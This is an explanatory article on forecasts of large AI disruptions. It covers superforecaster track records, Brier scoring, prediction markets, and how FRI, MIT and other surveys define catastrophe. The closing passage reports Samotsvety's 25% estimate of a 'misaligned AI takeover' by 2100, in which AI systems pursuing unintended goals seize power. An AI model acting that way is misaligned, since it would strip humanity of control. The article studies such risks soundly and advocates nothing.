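# Near-Term Forecasts of Large AI Disruptions by Superforecasters and Prediction Markets

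## Superforecasters, prediction markets and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI disruption are probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, mass unemployment or another large upheaval by a stated date, usually within a few years. Research groups, above all the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), collect these forecasts by surveying superforecasters, people who have placed among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments. Prediction markets let people trade contracts on future events, and readers treat the price as a probability. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from volunteers without any trading. AI systems now make forecasts too. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported that, according to FRI's analysis, they had matched superforecasters on FRI's running set of test questions.

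The same forecast, such as "5% by 2030", can deserve more or less weight depending on how the question was worded and how accurate the people or market behind it have been.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether it came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, shows how much these rules matter. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because the forecasters never said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) mentions a strict standard called the clairvoyance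 test, which requires a question to be clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of it means.

A sensible forecaster often starts from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a September 2011 question about whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. Their best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period.

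The usual measure of how such a forecast fares is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

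In the China Sea case, the event happened on 11 December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The best forecasters had been lowering their estimates as the deadline approached, which is normally right, and trained teams ended with an average score of 0.72, worse than if they had stayed at 20% throughout. (Mellers and colleagues report 1.44 because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.) Events with a probability of 20% do happen, so this single outcome is very little evidence that 20% was a bad forecast.

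Over many questions the score becomes informative. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of f earns on average

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when f equals p. The second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while forecasts of 10% and 30% both score 0.17. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Being off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, though, so it takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck.

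Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance, about one in five happen. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a person can be well calibrated by giving the base rate for every question, without any ability to tell which events will happen. A good Brier score requires both calibration and this ability. The score also depends on how difficult the questions are. Mellers and colleagues give the example that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson. Comparing two forecasters' scores therefore means little unless they answered the same questions.

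### Where superforecasters came from

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did the most to establish the idea of scoring political forecasts. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on topics such as the stability of states and the risk of war. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) recall in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock rejects the popular reading that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, because his experts struggled against well-informed outsiders and extrapolations from base rates, which are both much harder to beat than chance. He had also promised the experts anonymity, with no public winners or losers, so they had little reason to do their best.

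From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find out how good forecasts could get. Five research teams recruited volunteers and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government account of the contest, says that there were about 100 questions a year, that teams submitted forecasts every day, and that an independent evaluator scored them against the simple average of a separate group's forecasts.

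Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the correct side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of the control group by 60%. The project estimated that better statistics for combining answers added about 35%, while recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10%.

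After the first year, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, sorted them into five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. They did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their first-year scores had been luck. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of about 0.125 in the first week, against 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the figures were 0.035 and 0.13. All four figures are half the printed values, to put them on the single-term scale. Superforecasters still led after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for forecasters choosing which questions to answer.

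Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If rankings were pure chance, about 2% would have.

The experiment cannot easily separate the superforecasters' skill from their effort and the influence of their teammates. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. They also had able teammates and a flattering title. The project's leaders asked how well ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement, but left the question for future tournaments. The distinction hardly matters to a reader who only wants accurate numbers, as long as superforecasters keep making the same effort. They might not do so in a survey that asks for dozens of long-range estimates and never gives them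 a score.

FRI puts its questions about AI to experts, the general public and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters come from the IARPA tournament. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if they placed in the top 2% in any year of that tournament or were highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose operator, Good Judgment Inc., adds its best performers to the pool. Both contests are geopolitical, so forecasters could qualify without having been right about AI.

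### What the record covers

The tournament questions covered topics such as leadership changes, oil prices, elections and border clashes. They stayed open for 102 days on average, ranging from 2 to 418. Within that span, superforecasters were much more accurate than regular forecasters. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead.

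Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, have publicly corrected the better-known claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. No data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts. The available comparison covers 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, on which the project's pooled forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than a prediction market run inside the intelligence community. An algorithm produced the pooled forecasts by combining answers from superforecasters and regular volunteers. The result therefore supports the project's whole method but is little evidence of how well superforecasters perform individually.

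There is little evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts, and none of it comes from superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers, or to see their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the generalists, but had no advantage on borders (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell in both fields as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

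The study had 13 forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second, so Tetlock and colleagues present this result only as a reason for further research. Still, it is some evidence against the view that all forecasting beyond a few years is worthless. It also suggests that subject knowledge can matter more in long-range forecasting than the short tournaments would indicate, which weakens the case for always preferring a superforecaster's estimate to a specialist's.

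### Markets and platforms

Prediction markets derive probabilities from prices. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, people use real money to trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 20 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a 20% probability. Manifold works similarly but uses play money and lets users write their own questions. Metaculus participants submit probabilities instead of trading. The site pools their current forecasts into a single community forecast and scores individual forecasts once the question resolves.

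| Type | Example | Stake | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-money market | Kalshi, Polymarket | Cash | Price of a contract |
| Play-money market | Manifold | Site currency | Price of a contract |
| Forecasting platform | Metaculus | Score and reputation | Pooled probabilities |

The argument for real-money markets is that they reward people who know something and punish those who only think they do. It is not yet clear whether this makes the big markets more accurate than the alternatives. Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, and so has a stake in the answer. About 90% of Kalshi's trading volume was in sports betting. He judged 6,797 of roughly 194,000 markets potentially useful to anyone besides the bettors. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy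 in markets that lasted 90 days or more, but he found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Kalshi and Polymarket share too few questions with Manifold or Metaculus for a fair comparison, and he concluded that the two companies had not shown that their markets were better than older methods.

The Good Judgment Project ran markets and surveys side by side in the IARPA tournament, which allowed a more direct test. Kokotajlo cites Tetlock's figure that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. But when superforecasters got their own market in the fourth year, Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the project's pooled surveys. Who takes part, and how many of them know anything about the question, probably affects accuracy more than trading itself does.

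### Questions without a track record

All of this evidence comes from questions that could be resolved soon and scored in large numbers. Kokotajlo notes that IARPA also picked its questions so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Some large AI disruptions, by contrast, would be rare and others have never happened, so forecasters have no obvious base rate to start from.

People disagree about how serious this problem is. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, acknowledge a long line of sceptics who doubt that a unique event can have a probability. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that whether it has precedents depends on how one defines the class of comparable events. The tournament gives this reply some support, because forecasters did well on questions about events such as a Russian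 election or the Syrian war, even though no earlier year contained exactly the same ones. Kokotajlo adds that people who were accurate on some topics tended to be accurate on others, and that habits like starting from comparable cases look like general skills rather than ones specific to geopolitics.

That is a fair argument for listening to superforecasters about AI, but it is weaker for the gravest outcomes, because forecasting skill seems to develop through clear and repeated feedback. Groups with a record of good calibration, such as weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, all had such feedback, and so did the volunteers in the tournament. Nobody has had it on forecasts of AI catastrophes. Someone who has learned over hundreds of questions to judge when an event is 20% likely has had far less opportunity to learn the difference between 1% and 0.1%. Ezra Karger,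 FRI's research director, acknowledged in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the estimates his institute had collected could be too high or too low.

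## How "large disruption" is defined in forecasting questions

Two surveys published in 2026 produced very different forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they also defined catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), $100 billion in financial losses was enough, and the 272 AI experts surveyed gave 18 out of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a catastrophe required the death of a tenth of humanity, and the median expert gave it a 1% chance, assuming very rapid progress.

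These are the main measures of disruption in such surveys:

| Measure | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm event | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage | FRI |
| AI-caused catastrophe | AI causes the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start | FRI |
| Human extinction | No humans survive | Nobody |
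| Labour force participation | The share of adults working or looking for work reaches a stated level | Government statisticians |
| Technological Richter Scale | AI's effect on society matches that of a past technology | Nobody |
| General AI | More than half of an expert panel agree that it exists | The panel |

### Deaths and damage

The definitions of a major harm event and an AI-caused catastrophe come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Fifty deaths are enough for a major harm event. A catastrophe requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, so a disaster that killed 500 million would not count as one.

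The harm event can be met through either of two quite different thresholds, one for deaths and one for $100 billion in damage. An AI error that crashed one full airliner would meet the first, while a cyberattack that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would meet neither. A forecaster can therefore give this question a high probability without expecting damage on the scale of $100 billion.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to settle the question or reward the forecaster. Researchers sometimes ask instead about "existential catastrophe", a broader term that can include a permanent dystopia. FRI tried to use a broad definition in an earlier study but could not find satisfactory resolution criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the loss of humanity's long-term potential, so it kept only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A forecaster who mainly worried about a stable AI-backed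 tyranny would have had to give a low probability on that question.

A forecast depends on the question's deadline as well as its threshold for harm. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, an undated comparison of forecasting questions, describes a market with a 44% probability of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion before 2070. Another question had a much lower threshold, $100 billion or a million deaths, but its probability was lower because its deadline was much earlier.

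The answer format can matter even more. When FRI asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show how much each affected the answers.

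In LEAP's early rounds, FRI usually named an outside source whose figures would settle a question. If the figures were missing, FRI would decide with the help of experts from outside the panel, usually at least three. No official statistic counts deaths caused by AI, however, so settling a question about a harm event or catastrophe would probably require a judgement about cause, for example if a terrorist group used a chatbot for some of the work on a biological weapon. Forecasters already disagree about such cases. Some of LEAP's panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others saw risks such as pandemics and wars as separate from AI. Two people with the same expectations about the world could therefore give different probabilities for an "AI-caused" catastrophe because they define the term differently.

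FRI can be strict about its criteria. It asked LEAP's panel when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. FRI ruled that this restriction did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

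### Jobs, the Richter scale and expert votes

Labour force participation is much easier to check, because governments publish it regularly. In the United States the rate is about 62%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public to predict it for 2030 and 2050. But the rate alone does not show why participation changed. Populations are ageing, which lowers participation with or without AI, and even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts attributed to AI only about half of the fall they expected by 2050.

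Job counts have the same problem, and their labels can be misleading. LEAP's question about "white-collar" employment covers six occupations: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. Together they employed about 4.5 million Americans in May 2024. Customer service representatives, whose work is an obvious target for chatbots, are in the service-sector group with nurses and waiters, so a collapse in call-centre jobs would not change the white-collar figure.

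The forecaster Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards or social media. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for events that change the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. LEAP's experts think Level 8 is the most likely level for AI by 2040. Murphy and colleagues told respondents that they would never resolve this question because it is inherently subjective, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead. The scale measures the size of an effect regardless of whether it is good or bad, so someone could forecast Level 10 because they expect AI to end disease or because they expect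 it to wipe out humanity.

No statistic exists for whether an AI system is as capable as people in general, so FRI proposes to settle that question by a vote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the event is that more than 50% of LEAP's panellists agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

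- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so the meaning of the forecast depends on which version the panel saw.

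A vote turns a vague idea into something FRI can score. It also stops forecasters from being judged by their own definitions, since a respondent who would call any AI system "general" still has to predict how others will vote. But each forecast then combines a belief about AI with a belief about the voters. Few of today's panellists will be alive to vote in the 2090s, so a forecast that runs to 2100 is partly about the opinions of voters not yet chosen.

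### Three scenarios for 2030

Much of the disagreement about AI's effects could come from disagreement about how capable it will be. To separate the two, FRI wrote three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues give them in full:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few original solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements to solar cells or fusion reactor parts | Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months and invent revolutionary technologies |
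| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Could replace nearly all the staff | No human can outperform AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that mainstream publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
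| Business | Well-defined assistant's tasks of up to an hour | Operational projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Home robots | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Do household chores anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing, faster than most people |
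| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are on average 99.9% safer than human drivers and can go off-road |

The scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. A robot that can wash the dishes in any American home counts even if regulators keep it out of all of them. But the system has to be about as reliable as professionals who do the job, and the computing must cost no more than a professional's pay for the same amount of time.

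Each scenario also combines several capabilities that might not advance together. AI might write software at the rapid level while robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens, and no scenario in the table describes that combination. FRI acknowledged this and told respondents to choose the best overall match. Two people who expected the same world could therefore choose different scenarios, depending on how much weight they gave to robots.

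FRI mostly uses the scenarios for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe if progress is rapid. The overall probability is the sum of each conditional forecast multiplied by the probability of its scenario. The 1% at the start of this section covers only the rapid scenario, and the median expert gave 0.08% for the slow one.

### The dispute over LEAP's first scenario question

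The probabilities of the scenarios themselves were hard to obtain. In LEAP's first round, in mid-2025, FRI asked respondents "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues published the results that November and described these figures as a 23% chance of a rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress would plateau close to its current level.

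Critics objected that respondents had to pick one of three scenarios, with no "none of these" option, and that even the slowest was ambitious. Someone who expected AI to stall completely had to choose "slow". The slow scenario included dishwasher-loading robots by 2030, although the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. The comparison is loose because the scenario's robots work only in some homes and need help. Calling so much progress "slow" may also have encouraged people to expect more progress.

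One of the report's authors replied that the best match could include worlds slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that other LEAP questions covered extreme outcomes better. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. But he agreed that the report should have made clear that the figures referred to the best match.

The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A politician who expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain of victory. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a probability of q, and expects a share a of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and a share b to do so if it does not. The average share she should expect is

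qa + (1 − q)b

If a forecaster thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, her answer should be 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. Someone who trusts the panel completely would give the same answer only if she thought rapid progress was 23% likely, so the published average is consistent with either belief.

It is unclear whether respondents answered the question as worded. The question came with pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. If most respondents gave their own probabilities, FRI's original description was closer to what they meant than the question's wording was.

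FRI defended the vote as a way to score forecasts on something that people may still disagree about in 2030, and said that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on many other questions. That seems fair, as this was one of 18 questions. By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question correctly, but the probabilities that experts had in mind still cannot be recovered.

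Karger and colleagues asked a separate group directly how likely each scenario was to be the closest match. Their survey opened in October 2025, before the criticism, so the simpler wording was not a response to it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the average economist gave 14% to rapid progress and 47% to moderate, which leaves 39% for slow. Respondents still had no "none of these" option, but these figures are probabilities, so they are better than LEAP's vote shares for weighting conditional forecasts.

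### The MIT study and its broader catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants gave probabilities only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

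For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The main results assume "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. On that assumption, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest average probability of catastrophic harm, at 21.5%. If governments and organisations instead made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

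A harm could reach the catastrophic level in any of ten ways. The full scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech has put online, includes:

- more than a million deaths
- financial losses of $100 billion or more
- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent
- the collapse of democracy worldwide, or authoritarian rule that cannot be undone
- a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy

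The instructions were to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so meeting one item on this list was enough. Most of the items do not require any deaths.

LEAP's death threshold for a catastrophe is 800 times the one Saeri and colleagues use. They acknowledge this difference and note that forecasting tournaments using the 800-million-death threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their financial threshold widens the gap further. They raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion during testing because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

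The wording also did not clearly require a single disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described the catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the experts had to judge how much harm a risk would do over five years. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. At that rate, losses over five years would exceed $100 billion, and an expert who attributed most of them to AI could reasonably have called fraud catastrophic without expecting a sudden upheaval. The study does not show how many experts reasoned this way.

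Nobody will check the MIT forecasts against fixed criteria either, and doing so would be hard for a "global breakdown of truth and trust", another item on the scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that the items may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn against adding up the 24 probabilities, because the risks overlap and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one would become catastrophic.

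Some of the difference from LEAP probably comes from who took part. The MIT panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than proven forecasters. The trade publication IDM compared the panel's results with an estimate from a 2022 FRI tournament, which put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The two figures differ in participants, severity of the event and deadline, so the comparison cannot show which group was more pessimistic.

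LEAP's major harm event is a closer match because it has the same $100 billion damage threshold. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of coming by 2031 if it did happen. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15%, well within the range of the MIT results. The comparison is rough because LEAP's event needs just 50 deaths and can come from any AI risk, while the MIT experts judged each risk separately. Still, the two surveys are much closer here than their figures for "catastrophe" suggest.

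## Superforecasters' estimates of an AI-caused catastrophe

The median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and offered superforecasters and experts prizes for changing each other's minds.

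### How the tournament worked

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had recently published *The Precipice*, which included his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Many people quoted his estimates, but in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about several such risks at once.

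Tetlock's team advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are unusually interested in existential risk. In the notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the team asked applicants for their initial views on it. The team also approached many superforecasters personally. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, and about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

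Both groups were volunteers, which may have affected the results. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't think the risks were serious and would rather do something else, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most alarmed experts may have stayed away too, because they preferred to spend their time reducing the risks. Karger was less concerned about that, since the experts' answers resembled those in earlier surveys.

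The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other before revising again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

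Every participant answered the questions about existential risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their answers. They could update their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Most tournaments reward accuracy, but a small payment in 2100 would lead few people to change their forecasts now. For the short-range questions, FRI set aside money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. FRI rewarded the closest of those predictions. It also gave prizes to participants whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

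Reciprocal scoring assumes that predicting careful people's conclusions requires careful thought, so it depends on whose answers forecasters have to predict. In Karger's example, someone who had to guess a random New Yorker's opinion on a complex topic might simply say 50%. The headline XPT figures are participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing directly on the long-range questions.

### The two groups' forecasts

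Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI-caused catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI-caused extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI-caused extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Extinction here includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

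The AI experts' estimate of a catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and less than six times for 2100. But the gap grew from about a third of a percentage point to almost ten. Karger argued that the relevant comparison depends on the decision. Someone multiplying the probability by the damage from a disaster should look at the ratio, while someone who wants to keep the risk below a threshold, such as 5%, needs the absolute level.

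The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.0001% chance of extinction by 2030, or one in a million, is best read as a rough figure. The public's estimates fell enormously when FRI changed the question's format and added examples, and as of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried this with superforecasters or experts.

The AI experts and superforecasters gave almost identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Both groups could draw on geological and astronomical evidence of how often asteroids strike, but they had no comparable base rate for AI.

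Superforecasters estimated a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, about half their 4% estimate for nuclear weapons. However, they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined. The experts from all fields gave 20% and 6%.

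Superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention despite its low probability. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons first in dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending. They may have thought AI risk was neglected, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely.

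### Did the groups disagree about AI progress?

The experts expected powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but not by enough to explain the gap. The experts predicted that an AI system would have a long list of advanced capabilities by 2046, and the superforecasters predicted 2060, both well before the end of the century.

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high. (The follow-up asked about extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it, so part of the increase could come from the wording.)

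Superforecasters and AI experts differed more about how powerful AI would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Superforecasters seem to have expected institutions to absorb even very capable AI gradually, as they have absorbed other technologies, which would give them less reason to fear a sudden disaster.

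### Four months of argument

The discussions changed few minds. The median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, while the median AI expert's fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still roughly eight times the superforecasters'. Karger cautioned that news during those months might have caused some of the change, and that the forecasts were not independent, which makes the statistical test of convergence less reliable.

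Some exchanges were unproductive. For example, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion. In other cases, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate updated their forecast.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on long-term questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

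That pattern fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out a more charitable one. If AI becomes dangerous only once it is very powerful, a worried forecaster should expect the near future to look fairly normal. Karger made a similar point in his 2024 interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line near its start. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way.

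The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts also tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 1.82%. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. If predicting other people's views is a sign of good judgement, these results favour the lower estimates.

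There are good reasons to give this little weight. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* proposes a better test, which is to check in 2030 whether the people who were accurate over five to eight years had different views about long-term risk.

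More discussion would probably not have settled the disagreement about AI risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, that the sceptics gave 0.12%, and that the two groups barely moved towards each other.

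### Samotsvety's much higher estimate

In the same year as the XPT, another small group of successful forecasters, Samotsvety, gave a far higher estimate. The team started on the forecasting site INFER, where its three founders took three of the top four places on the leaderboard. It later recruited people with strong records elsewhere, including some superforecasters.

Eleven of its members estimated the probability of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize power from humanity. Their combined estimate was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe prevented such systems from being built. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest on a scale of odds.

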